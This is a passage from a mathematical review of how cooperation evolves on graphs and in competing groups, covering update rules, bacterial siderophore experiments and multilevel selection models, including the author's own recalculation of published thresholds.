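- If the tip dies, the cooperator behind it competes with the defectors beside it. The payoffs are 5 and 4. Both sides received help from the tip, so that help gives neither an advantage.

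In both cases the cooperator is ahead by b − ck, which is 1 here.

These gaps affect the fixation probability, which is approximately 1/N + w(b − ck)/2 under death–birth updating and 1/N − wck/2 under birth–death updating. With these payoffs, N = 1,000 and w = 0.0001, the probabilities are 0.105 and 0.085 per cent respectively, compared with 0.1 per cent for a neutral newcomer.

Clustering and competition can also be separated. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, consider a well-mixed population in which two competing individuals always play each other, plus k − 1 random partners each. A cooperator competing with a defector gives it b in one of its k games and gets nothing back, so the cooperator's disadvantage per game grows from c to c + b/k. The following table adds the two graph cases and shows a cooperator's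 average advantage per game over a competing defector.

| | Rivals do not play each other | Rivals play each other |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | −c | −c − b/k |
| Clustering | −c + b/k (death–birth) | −c (birth–death) |

Clustering gives a cooperator one extra cooperating neighbour out of k, which is worth b/k per game. Helping a rival puts the cooperator at a disadvantage of the same size. The two effects cancel under birth–death updating, but under death–birth updating cooperators get only the gain.

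The table also shows that the birth–death graph's benefit to cooperators depends on the baseline, although they lose in all three populations. The graph helps them by b/k compared with a population that reshuffles partners but still makes rivals play each other, and not at all compared with the standard well-mixed population.

### The cancellation without approximation

The cancellation holds without pair approximation. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) describes death–birth updating as a comparison between an individual and others two steps away. Under pairwise comparison, an individual compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour, one step away, before deciding whether to copy that neighbour. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that pairwise comparison and birth–death updating lead to the same replicator equation under weak selection.

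With t₁ and t₂ again standing for the expected times during which individuals one or two random steps apart have different strategies, the one-step condition is

b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁

On a regular graph, t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2, so the condition becomes −b > c(N − 1). This is the condition for a well-mixed population, and it does not depend on k. The death–birth condition depends on k because a random walk can return to its start in two steps, which it cannot do in one.

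*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* proves the same result for every graph on which the edge weights at each vertex have the same sum, even if some individuals have many more neighbours than others. Its explanation is that helping a neighbour makes the neighbour's offspring more likely to take the helper's place.

### Between the two rules

Imitation updating combines both kinds of competition. When one of an individual's neighbours may change strategy, the individual competes with that neighbour's k neighbours (itself included, as in the random walks) and with the neighbour's existing strategy. When its own strategy is at stake, it competes with its k direct neighbours. Over all its neighbours, that makes k² two-step comparisons and 2k one-step comparisons, a ratio of k to 2. Weighting the two advantages in the table accordingly gives

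k(b/k − c) + 2(−c) = b − (k + 2)c

The extra 2 in the threshold therefore comes from competition between direct neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had expected imitation to favour defectors, because a defector at the edge of a cluster earns more than the cooperator next to it and so is less likely to change strategy. In *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) varied how much weight the existing individual's own success carries. They found that under weak selection any such weight hinders cooperation, and that above a certain weight no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour it.

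The order of birth and death matters here only because fitness affects reproduction. Hauert and Miękisz note that birth–death updating does support cooperation if fitness affects survival instead. In that case, a random individual reproduces first, and its neighbours compete to avoid being replaced. These neighbours are two steps apart, and most do not play each other. Hauert and Miękisz conclude that cooperators do better the less their rivals and partners overlap.

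Real populations do not follow either order strictly. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, studied a rule that uses death–birth updating with probability δ at each step and birth–death updating otherwise. The average advantage per game is then δb/k − c, so cooperation needs

b/c > k/δ

Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the same mixture in *Mixed updating in structured populations*. They prove that, for every δ, a neutral newcomer on a regular graph has a 1/N chance of taking over, so the mixture does not change the benchmark.

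Zukewich and colleagues rightly emphasise that cooperation is impossible only under pure birth–death updating, and that results based on it may not survive a small change in the rule. But a small share of death–birth steps helps cooperation very little in practice. With four neighbours, the required benefit-to-cost ratio is 8 if half the steps are death–birth and 40 if a tenth are.

The value δ might take in nature depends on how places become free. Brewster and colleagues describe an ecological model by Dew and Overton in which some individuals die spontaneously, at rate Δ, and newborns displace others, at rate φ. The share of death–birth steps is then Δ/(φ + Δ). On this reading, a forest where seedlings mostly wait for old trees to fall is closer to death–birth updating than a crowded colony where new cells displace their neighbours.

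### The older argument about limited dispersal

Biologists knew about this cancellation more than a decade before Ohtsuki and colleagues compared update rules on graphs. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed with a mathematical model that altruism does not evolve more easily just because offspring stay near their parents. A common argument had been that it should, because neighbours are then relatives and help goes to those who share the helper's genes. Individuals in the model live in patches of equal size and help others in their patch. Some of their offspring stay and the rest disperse. Less dispersal makes the members of a patch more closely related, but it also makes the extra offspring that result from help compete with relatives for a fixed number of places. The two effects cancel exactly, so the condition for altruism does not depend on the dispersal rate.

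Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin reached a similar conclusion in the same year with computer simulations in which offspring always settled close to their parents. Altruists formed clusters and helped each other, but their surplus offspring could not move elsewhere, and selfish neighbours invaded the clusters.

The same reasoning explains the birth–death result. When a cooperator helps a neighbour, the neighbour has more offspring, and each of them replaces one of the neighbour's k neighbours. With probability 1/k, this is the helper itself. The others are less closely related to the helper than the neighbour is, but the chance of replacing the helper, which is fully related to itself, offsets this. In a large population, the individuals replaced are therefore on average as closely related to the helper as the neighbour that gained, so the helper's relatives gain nothing overall, while the helper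 still loses c.

Taylor, Day and Wild applied this approach to graphs in 2007. They calculated inclusive fitness, which is an act's effect on the actor plus its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Zukewich and colleagues note that this gave the same difference between death–birth and birth–death updating. The agreement matters because the method does not use the clusters and pairs that pair approximation uses.

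### Experiments with bacteria

In bacteria, biologists can vary relatedness and the scale of competition separately. They most often use *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which secretes siderophores, molecules that collect scarce iron. Making siderophores uses up a cell's resources, but nearby cells can benefit from them too, including mutants that make none.

Relatedness depends on how an experimenter starts each culture. The review *War and peace* explains that it is high when a single clone founds each subpopulation and low when several clones do. Producers outcompete non-producers when relatedness is high and lose to them when it is low.

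The scale of competition depends on how the experimenter starts the next round. Suppose a tube of producers grows to 10 million cells and a tube of non-producers to 5 million. If each tube contributes the same number of cells to the next round, competition is local, and producers still make up half the population despite growing more. If the experimenter pools the tubes before taking a sample, competition is global, and producers make up two thirds.

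Griffin, West and Buckling (2004) varied relatedness and local competition in *P. aeruginosa*. Higher relatedness led to more siderophore production, as the usual argument predicts, but more local competition led to less. Relatedness alone was therefore not enough to predict whether cooperation would evolve. In a later, more direct test of Taylor's prediction, limited dispersal alone did not favour cooperation. Cooperation did better when individuals dispersed in groups, which kept relatives together but reduced competition between them.

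Local competition can also favour harming others. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) found that spiteful strains did better under local than under global competition, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness. Spiteful strains have few unrelated victims nearby when relatedness is high. They have more when it is intermediate, and if competition is local, neighbours that may carry the same spiteful gene take the victims' places.

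None of these experiments reproduces either update rule, because the cells do not sit on a graph with a fixed number of neighbours and they divide many times before a transfer replaces the whole population at once. Local competition resembles birth–death updating in the most important respect, since cells compete with the cells they help. Global competition separates partners from rivals, as death–birth updating does, but whole tubes also gain or lose according to how well they grow, which is closer to competition between groups.

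*Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil* (Luján, Gómez and Buckling, 2015) compares a structured habitat with a mixed one, using a related species in compost. Producers alone grew better than non-producers alone. Rare non-producers could invade a population of producers but could not displace it. When the researchers shook the bacteria in a mixture of soil and water, non-producers did better. Soil structure therefore seems to protect producers. However, the experiment does not show which individuals compete for the same places, so it cannot distinguish between the update rules.

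The effect of relatedness may also be weaker outside the laboratory. In *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) found no effect of relatedness in a complex community. They argue that relatedness matters less when other species can use the siderophores too.

A more basic objection is that siderophore production may not be cooperation at all. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Extracellular microbial products*, Zhang and Rainey showed in 2013 that non-producing mutants in one selection experiment had adapted in their own right rather than living off producers as cheats. If that were generally true, we could learn little about the prisoner's dilemma from these experiments. In the compost, however, non-producers grew less well on their own and gained when producers were common, as expected if they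 were exploiting the producers' siderophores.

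## Competing groups, each on a regular graph: the donation game

In a single well-mixed population, defectors win at any benefit-to-cost ratio. They also win on a regular graph with birth–death updating. Cooperation can survive in both settings if the population consists of many groups and those with a high average payoff replace the others.

Cooney and colleagues found that under birth–death updating a graph always makes cooperation harder to sustain, and that under death–birth updating it does so when b is only slightly larger than c. Both findings come from an equation that leaves out how fast strategies spread within a group. Including that speed seems to reverse both findings.

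### One equation for two levels of competition

In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) trace the model to Luo and Mattingly, who studied two types of individual, one that always reproduced faster and one that helped its group. Later versions take the reproduction rates from the payoffs of a game.

The model assumes so many groups, each so large, that a density f(t, x) can describe them. The area under f between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, for example, is the share of groups at time t in which 80 to 90 per cent of the members cooperate. The density changes according to

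∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) f] + λ f [G(x) − Ḡ]

The first term on the right describes competition inside groups. Under the replicator equation, each group moves along the x axis at velocity x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), and the term is the number of groups arriving at x minus the number leaving. In a prisoner's dilemma this velocity is negative, so every mixed group moves towards full defection.

The second term describes competition between groups. Groups whose payoff G(x) is above the average over all groups, Ḡ, become more common, and groups below it become rarer. The factor λ is the relative strength of group competition, Λw_G/w_I.

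In the donation game, π_C − π_D is −c and G(x) is (b − c)x. Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2, and every value of x is equally common at the start, so f = 1 everywhere. At x = 0.8, the drift inside groups lowers the density at a rate of 0.6, because more groups leave that value of x than arrive at it. Group competition raises the density at a rate of 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. The two terms also cancel at every other x, so the distribution never changes. Half of all individuals keep cooperating even though every mixed group is losing cooperators.

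### How much group competition cooperation needs

The outcome depends on how many groups consist almost entirely of cooperators at the start. Cooney measures their scarcity by the Hölder exponent θ. For small y, the share of groups with a fraction of defectors below y is proportional to y^θ. If all compositions are equally common, θ = 1, so 10 per cent of groups have fewer than 10 per cent defectors and 1 per cent have fewer than 1 per cent. With the density 2(1 − x), θ = 2 and these shares drop to 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

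A short argument shows how θ enters the threshold. Take a group with very few defectors. Their share grows roughly like e^(gt), where g = π_D(1) − π_C(1) is what an individual gains by defecting when everyone else cooperates. A group that still has few defectors at time t must therefore have started with e^(gt) times fewer. By the definition of θ, such groups were rarer at the start by a factor of e^(−θgt). Meanwhile, group competition multiplies them, relative to all-defector groups, by e^(λ[G(1) − G(0)]t). Highly cooperative groups hold their own if the second effect is stronger than the first, which requires λ to exceed

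λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]/[G(1) − G(0)]

For the donation game this is θc/(b − c).

Cooney derived the same threshold from the steady state. A steady state with exponent θ must have an average payoff of

Ḡ = G(1) − (θ/λ)[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]

and it can exist only if this is higher than the payoff of an all-defector group. In the donation game, the long-run share of cooperators is then 1 − λ*/λ. In the example above, λ* = 1 and λ = 2, which gives one half. If the groups had started with θ = 2 instead, λ* would be 2 and cooperation would die out, although the game and the group competition are the same.

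Cooney conjectured that populations above the threshold converge to this steady state. In *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021), Cooney and Mori later proved when cooperation collapses and when it persists.

The dependence on θ is a weakness of the model as a description of real groups. If a small share of groups had no defectors, θ would be 0 and any amount of group competition would preserve cooperation, because the model has no mutation to introduce defectors. If no group started with more than 95 per cent cooperators, cooperation would be lost however strong the group competition was. Real groups have a limited number of members and occasional mutants or migrants, so neither extreme is realistic.

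Alexiou and Cooney instead modeled competition between pairs of groups, in which a copy of the winning group replaces the losing one. They proved that cooperation still dies out when group competition is too weak. Their formula for the threshold is a conjecture, but numerical solutions agree well with it.

### A finite number of groups

Cooney and colleagues also analysed a finite population, building on a model by Traulsen and Nowak. The population consists of M well-mixed groups of n individuals. Group events are so rare that each group becomes all cooperators or all defectors before the next event. A lone cooperator must first take over its own group by chance, and that group must then take over the population.

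The question is when this is more likely than the same success for a lone defector. The answer depends on W = w_G/w_I, the ratio of the selection intensities at the two levels. In the donation game W must exceed

W* = [(n − 1)/(M − 1)] × c/(b − c)

(The paper has M − 2 instead of M − 1, but the product it derives the formula from has M − 1 factors.) The last fraction is the same as in λ*, but θ is absent because the process starts from one mutant instead of a range of mixed groups. The number and size of the groups now matter. With b = 2 and c = 1, W* is 0.09 for a hundred groups of ten and 11 for ten groups of a hundred. Small groups help because a lone cooperator has fewer defectors to replace by chance.

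### A graph inside each group

Cooney and colleagues added a regular graph by replacing the well-mixed replicator equation inside each group with Ohtsuki and Nowak's version for graphs. When a cooperator meets a defector, this version adds m to the cooperator's payoff and subtracts m from the defector's. The group's average payoff in the donation game stays at (b − c)x, because a cooperator loses c and gives its partner b in every game, whoever the partner is. So the graph changes only the numerator of λ*, where c becomes c − m.

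For death–birth updating this gives

λ* = θk(ck − b)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)(b − c)]

Compared with well-mixed groups, the effect depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio:

- If b/c is between 1 and 1 + 2/k, the graph raises λ*.
- If b/c is between 1 + 2/k and k, it lowers λ*.
- If b/c is above k, cooperators spread inside each group and need no group competition.

With b = 1.2 and c = 1, λ* is 5θ for well-mixed groups, 6.75θ at k = 3 and 5θ at k = 10. With b = 2, λ* is θ for well-mixed groups and 0.75θ at k = 3.

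The change at b/c = 1 + 2/k occurs because m changes sign there. Clustering helps cooperators in proportion to b − c, the payoff each gets when two cooperators play, which is close to zero when b is barely above c. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector gets b + c more than the cooperator. In the payoff shift, b − c has k + 1 times the weight of b + c, but below b/c = 1 + 2/k the weighted b − c is still smaller than b + c.

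Birth–death updating multiplies the well-mixed λ* by k/(k − 2) for every b/c, so the threshold triples at k = 3, doubles at k = 4 and rises by a quarter at k = 10. Imitation updating has an effect between those of the other two rules. It raises λ* when b/c is below 1 + 6/k, or below 3 when k = 3.

Cooney and colleagues also give formulas for the b/c that cooperation needs at a given λ. The last three columns show these formulas at k = 3.

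| Inside each group | Critical b/c, one group | Critical b/c, competing groups | λ = 0.2θ | λ = θ | λ = 5θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | none | 1 + θ/λ | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Death–birth | k | 1 + k(k − 1)θ/[(k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 2.58 | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Imitation | k + 2 | 1 + k(k + 1)θ/[(k + 3)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 3.86 | 2.33 | 1.36 |
| Birth–death | none | 1 + kθ/[(k − 2)λ] | 16.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

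In the paper's death–birth result, a graph lowers the critical ratio if the number of neighbours, k, is above 2λ/θ. This is the same boundary as before, because well-mixed groups need a ratio of 1 + θ/λ, and a graph helps at that ratio if 1 + θ/λ > 1 + 2/k, or k > 2λ/θ. Strong group competition can sustain cooperation even in games with a small benefit, and in those games the formula implies that small neighbourhoods are harmful.

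The best number of neighbours can therefore be intermediate, whereas in a single group fewer neighbours are always better. The paper emphasises this contrast, but in the donation game the gain can be tiny. At λ = 5θ, the best number of neighbours is about 20, which gives a critical ratio of 1.199 instead of 1.2.

### How fast defectors spread inside the groups

Ohtsuki and Nowak left out the speed factor, which is harmless in a single population because the same strategy eventually wins either way. Speed matters with competing groups because if defectors take twice as long to spread inside a group, cooperative groups have twice as long to copy themselves.

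Cooney and colleagues used the equation without the factor. They caution that a rigorous derivation of their two-level model may require "a careful analysis of the relative selection rates at the two levels". They do not carry out that analysis, and the calculation below is not in their paper.

As the previous section showed, under birth–death updating defectors on a graph spread (k − 2)/(k − 1) times as fast as in a well-mixed population. λ* is therefore also (k − 2)/(k − 1) times its well-mixed value. At k = 3, this is half the well-mixed value, whereas the published formula gives three times that value.

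Suppose c = 1, w = 0.01 and a group starts with 10 per cent defectors. Defectors need about 220 generations to reach 50 per cent in a well-mixed group and about 440 on a graph with k = 3. Without its factor, the equation would give 73 generations for the graph.

For death–birth updating, the supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues contains the full expression. In the donation game, the expected change in x per replacement is

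w(k − 2)(b − ck)x(1 − x)/[(k − 1)N]

Here N is the size of the group, and individuals add up their payoffs over k games. To compare this with a well-mixed group, payoffs have to be averages per game, which means dividing by k. Time also has to be in generations of N replacements each, the unit that *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* uses, which means multiplying by N. The result is

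w(k − 2)(b/k − c)x(1 − x)/(k − 1)

A well-mixed group has −wcx(1 − x). Dividing one by the other shows that the graph multiplies λ* by

(k − 2)(k − b/c)/[k(k − 1)]

This is below 1 whenever b/c > 1, since k − 2 < k and k − b/c < k − 1. It approaches 1 as k grows, as expected. A separate derivation in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* has the same k-dependent factor, (k − 2)/[k(k − 1)N], before a choice of time scale removes it. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them would not change the comparison if individuals in the well-mixed groups also played k games each and groups competed on total payoffs.

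The same steps for imitation updating give k(k − 2)(k + 2 − b/c)/[(k + 1)²(k − 1)], which is also always below 1.

A second check, using the finite model, does not depend on speed, because each group settles on one strategy before the next group event and only the fixation probabilities inside groups matter. Under weak selection, the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D in a well-mixed group is about 1 − w(n − 1)c. For a large graph with death–birth updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula gives 1 + w(n − 1)(b/k − c), again with averaged payoffs. The graph therefore multiplies W* by 1 − b/(ck), which lowers it for every benefit-to-cost ratio. Under birth–death updating, the ratio is the same as in a well-mixed group, so W* does not change. Under imitation updating, the factor is (k + 2 − b/c)/(k + 1).

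The table shows the threshold at k = 3 as a multiple of its value for well-mixed groups.

| Update rule | b/c | λ* as published | λ* with speed restored | W*, rare group events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Death–birth | 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Imitation | 1.2 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Imitation | 2 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Birth–death | 1.2 or 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

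In the last two columns, a graph never raises the threshold λ*. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, death–birth updating at k = 3 lowers λ* from 5θ to 1.5θ, whereas the published formula raises it to 6.75θ. If λ = 10θ, the long-run share of cooperators is 50 per cent in well-mixed groups, 85 per cent on the graph with the speed restored, and 32.5 per cent on the graph under the published formula. With the speed restored, λ* also rises steadily with k, so an intermediate number of neighbours no longer has an advantage. In the donation game, sparse graphs would then favour cooperation in competing groups, just as they do in a single group with death–birth updating.

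More surprisingly, a graph can help cooperation under birth–death updating when groups compete. With this rule, a graph cannot sustain cooperation in a single population, but it delays the defectors' takeover. The benefit of that delay depends on how often group events happen. When they are very rare, defectors have time to take over anyway and the benefit vanishes, which is why W* stays the same.

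The published formulas are still correct solutions of the published equation, but the comparison between different values of k is not valid, because the same λ stands for a different strength of group competition on each graph. The comparison would be valid only if group events slowed down in step with the spread of strategies inside groups, and nothing in the model makes them do so.

The recalculation assumes weak selection and large groups, and it relies on pair approximation. It also assumes that a copied group keeps its members' arrangement on the graph, or at least that clusters have enough time to form again between group events. The best test would be a simulation of the whole process with actual graphs inside the groups.

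### Groups that compete only with their neighbours

In the models so far, any group could replace any other, and only the individuals within each group interacted on a sparse network. In some other models, each group is well mixed but has only a few neighbouring groups.

Cooperation can suffer when groups compete only with nearby groups. Cooney and colleagues report that Akdeniz and van Veelen placed groups on a ring with this kind of local competition, which lowered the fixation probability of cooperation relative to that of defection. This happens because the cancellation described in the previous section also occurs between groups. Cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so they often replace each other.

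Links between groups can also help people compare them. In *When groups attract* (2026), individuals tend to imitate members of groups with a high average payoff. In a single well-mixed group, there is no other group to compare. A member shared by several groups can learn from the most successful one, which usually has a high proportion of cooperators. In one of the paper's examples, groups of seven produced more cooperation than smaller or larger groups.

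*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) presents a model in which it is harder for cooperation to evolve than in the earlier ones. Selection inside each group still favours defectors, but groups also play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, so a cooperative group loses out to a less cooperative neighbour. If any group could meet any other, selection would act against cooperation both within and between groups.

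The simulation places a thousand groups, each of about a hundred individuals, on a ring. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, rather than one of two strategies. Someone at level x who meets a partner at level y earns 2.5y − x, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 2.5. Each group plays the same game against its two neighbours, using its members' average level. Groups reproduce by splitting at random into two parts, one of which takes over a neighbouring site. All groups start out statistically alike, with an average level of about 0.5, so the differences between them come from random splitting and mutation. Unlike in Cooney's model, cooperation does not depend on having highly cooperative groups at the start.

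Each update picks a group from the whole ring, then one of that group's two neighbours. Payoffs can influence either choice.

- When a group with a high payoff splits and replaces a random neighbour, cooperation disappears. This corresponds to ordinary birth–death updating, and it fails even without any selection inside groups.
- When a group splits and replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff, cooperation can persist.
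- When a group dies and the neighbour with the higher payoff fills its place, cooperation can also persist, at a somewhat lower level.
- When a group with a low payoff dies and a random neighbour fills its place, cooperation disappears.

Payoffs therefore have to affect the choice between neighbours. They need not affect the first step, which selects the group that dies or splits, and they often reduce cooperation when they do. When the better neighbour fills an empty place, cooperation is highest if the group that dies is chosen at random. When a group splits and replaces its worse neighbour, choosing the splitting group at random is best for cooperation if there is no selection inside groups or if groups split very unevenly. With stronger selection inside groups and more even splitting, a moderate preference for successful groups works better.

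The same pattern holds for individuals, where birth–death updating supports cooperation if payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. Choosing between a group's two neighbours compares groups two steps apart, which do not play each other. If a successful group is instead chosen from the whole ring and replaces a random neighbour, it competes with the groups it has just helped.

Selection inside groups still limits how much cooperation survives. On a square grid of 2,500 groups, with four neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4.5, the average level of cooperation was 0.59. Doubling the strength of selection inside groups lowered it to 0.51. More uneven splitting raised cooperation, because it made groups differ more from each other.

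Both benefit-to-cost ratios are slightly above the number of neighbouring groups, 2.5 for two neighbours and 4.5 for four. In a single population with death–birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is already favoured at these ratios. Ispolatov and colleagues report no simulations with lower ratios. Selection between neighbours is also as strong as possible in their model, since the better or worse of them is always chosen. It is therefore unclear whether b/c > k applies to groups as it does to individuals.

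## Competing groups when a mix of cooperators and defectors earns most

In the donation game, every extra cooperator raises a group's average payoff, so competition between groups always favours the most cooperative ones. Not every prisoner's dilemma works like this. Some yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose outside the cell into sugars that any nearby cell can use. Other cells use the sugars without spending resources on the enzyme. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a yeast population can do best when it contains both types. About a tenth of yeast strains do not produce invertase, according to *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010).

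In the payoff table used so far, a mix of cooperators and defectors earns most when the synergy d is negative enough. Cooperation then has diminishing returns, because two cooperators who meet produce less than twice what each would give a defector. Competition between groups no longer pushes towards full cooperation, and a graph affects both how much a mixed group earns and how fast defectors spread in it.

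### Where the group payoff peaks

The average payoff of a well-mixed group is still G(x) = (b − c)x + dx². The papers on this model use three other letters:

- α = d is the synergy.
- β = −c is what a cooperator gets from a game with a defector.
- γ = b − c is what a cooperator and a defector earn between them in one game.

In these letters G(x) = γx + αx². If α is negative, the curve peaks at

x* = γ/(−2α) = (b − c)/(−2d)

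as long as this is below 1. Otherwise full cooperation is best. In a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators always earn more than two defectors, so γ + α is positive and x* is above one half.

Negative synergy makes cooperation harder to sustain in two ways. A defector among cooperators gains c − d instead of c, and an all-cooperator group earns b − c + d instead of b − c. For well-mixed groups the threshold is therefore

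λ* = θ(c − d)/(b − c + d)

where θ again measures how scarce nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, λ* is 0.67θ without synergy and 4θ with d = −1.

The second of these games is the main example in both Cooney's paper and the one by Cooney and colleagues, with γ = 3/2, α = −1 and β = −1. Its payoffs are R = 0.5, S = −1, T = 2.5 and P = 0. A well-mixed group earns the most, 0.5625, when 75 per cent of its members cooperate, and 0.5 when they all do. The papers vary β while keeping γ, α and θ = 2 fixed. In the original payoffs, this means lowering the cost c and the benefit b by the same amount, which leaves the group payoff unchanged and weakens the temptation to defect.

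### Three kinds of game when everyone has three neighbours

A regular graph with death–birth updating adds m to a lone cooperator's payoff and takes m from a lone defector's. The formula for m splits into two terms:

m = (R − P)/(k − 2) − (T − S)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

As in the donation game, the first term helps cooperators and the second hurts them. The graph does not change the payoffs of all-cooperator and all-defector groups, so in the published model it lowers λ* exactly when m is positive. With P = 0, that means

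k + 1 > (T − S)/R

Negative synergy reduces R but leaves T and S alone, so a group needs more neighbours per member before the graph helps.

For k = 3, the outcome depends on how 3b + 4d compares with the cost:

- If 3b + 4d is below 5c, the graph raises λ*.
- If it is between 5c and 9c, the graph lowers λ*, but cooperation still needs group competition.
- If it is above 9c, cooperators increase when they are rare, even without group competition.

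With d = 0, the two boundaries are b/c = 5/3 and b/c = 3, as in the donation game. With γ = 3/2 and α = −1, they are c = 1/4 and c = 1/12. The main example, with c = 1, is far inside the first region. Cooney places the game with c = 0.1 in the third region, but 3b + 4d = 0.8 is less than 9c = 0.9, so the game belongs in the second.

Even in the third region, the graph alone may sustain little cooperation. With c = 0.05, cooperators and defectors coexist inside each group, but only 5 per cent are cooperators. In the published model, cooperation rises above that level only if λ exceeds 4.21, while well-mixed groups need a λ above 4.20 to sustain any cooperation. Cooney proves that if x* is below 1, death–birth updating on a graph with k ≥ 3 can never make full cooperation stable inside a group, so without group competition it can produce at most a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

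### More neighbours, then fewer

The table gives λ* under death–birth updating for the published example with three different costs.

| Cost c | Well-mixed | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Lowest value on a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (β = −1) | 8.00 | 9.50 | 8.40 | 8.11 | 7.91 at k = 11 |
| 0.5 (β = −1/2) | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 5.89 | 5.85 at k = 7 |
| 0.2 (β = −1/5) | 4.80 | 4.70 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 at k = 5 |

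In every row an intermediate number of neighbours gives the lowest threshold, because as k grows the helpful term of m shrinks roughly like 1/k and the harmful term like 1/k². On a very sparse graph the harmful term is larger if T − S is large compared with R. On a denser graph the helpful term is larger, but eventually both vanish and the threshold returns to its well-mixed value. In the first row T − S is seven times R, so the graph starts to help above k = 6 and helps most at k = 11. Three neighbours are best only if R is more than 0.3 times T − S, which in this family of games requires a cost below 1/12.

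Cooney offers a different intuition, that moderate clustering leaves more of the mixed pairs that contribute most to the group's payoff. This cannot explain the thresholds, because the only group payoffs that affect λ* are those of all-cooperator and all-defector groups, which contain no mixed pairs and earn the same at every k. The donation game also has an intermediate optimum in the published model, although mixed pairs have no special value in that game.

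When the temptation to defect is strong, the harm at small k is much larger than the gain at the best k. With c = 1, three neighbours raise the threshold by 19 per cent and eleven lower it by 1 per cent. With c = 0.5, the figures are 8 and 2.5 per cent. The graph helps at every k only with c = 0.2, lowering the threshold by 2 per cent at k = 3 and 5 per cent at k = 5. If the published thresholds are right, avoiding a very small number of neighbours matters more than choosing the ideal number.

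But these thresholds also leave out the speed at which strategies spread on a graph. That speed factor depends on k and the update rule, not on the payoffs, so the correction from the donation game applies here too. For c = 1, it lowers λ* from 9.5 to about 2.1 at k = 3 and from 7.9 to about 6.4 at k = 11, compared with 8 in well-mixed groups. As in the donation game, the graph no longer hinders cooperation after the correction, and three neighbours become the best choice.

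In the published model with imitation updating, having three neighbours is harmful in every prisoner's dilemma with x* below 1. The thresholds in the example are 13, 9 and 6.6 for the three costs, instead of 8, 6 and 4.8. Birth–death updating raises them further, to 20, 14 and 10.4. Restoring the speed lowers the threshold for the first cost to about 2.4 under imitation updating and 3.3 under birth–death updating.

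Imitation also produces an optimum at intermediate k that does not depend on speed. Cooney plots all games with x* below 1 on a plane with x* on one axis and β/α on the other, then measures the area in which cooperators can persist inside a single group. Under death–birth updating, this area is largest at k = 3. Under imitation, it is zero at k = 3, then grows and then shrinks as k increases. The paper puts the maximum at k = 6, but it misplaces one corner of the area, and correcting the corner moves the maximum to k = 10. So even without group competition, the sparsest graph does not always support cooperation in the most games.

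### Why group competition cannot reach the best payoff

In the example, well-mixed groups earn the most when 75 per cent of their members cooperate. Even very strong competition between groups does not fill the population with these groups. The long-run average payoff in the model never exceeds 0.5, the payoff of an all-cooperator group. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection.

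Their proof starts with a group that still contains some cooperators after a very long time and traces it back through the groups from which it was copied. Defectors increased throughout this line, so earlier groups had fewer of them. For almost all of its history, the line must have been very close to full cooperation and earned about 0.5. It earned more only while passing through the profitable mixtures.

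That passage can increase the number of copies by only a limited factor. For c = 1, a well-mixed group earns more than 0.5 while between 50 and 100 per cent of its members cooperate. The extra payoff over the whole passage adds up to at most 0.085, so the line has at most e^(0.085λ) times as many copies as it would with a constant payoff of 0.5. At λ = 20 this is a factor of about 5.5, however long the process runs.

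The average payoff in the population cannot stay above 0.5. If it did, every line of groups would grow more slowly than the average for nearly all of its history, and a one-off factor of 5.5 could not make up for that. The shares of all groups would then shrink towards zero, which is impossible because they must add up to one.

Groups thus pass through the profitable mixtures on their way to defection. A group with 75 per cent cooperators can copy itself, but its copies inherit its defectors and decline too. New groups of this kind have to come from groups with even fewer defectors, which earn close to 0.5, because the model has no mutation or migration and a copied group keeps its exact composition.

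*Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports the same limit for every two-player, two-strategy game with a mixed optimum, which the population does not reach however strongly groups compete. In some of these games, the population ends up with more cooperators than is best for the group, rather than fewer. The result depends on how groups compete, and *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) lists as an open question how far it extends to groups that compete in pairs.

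### How a graph changes what a group earns

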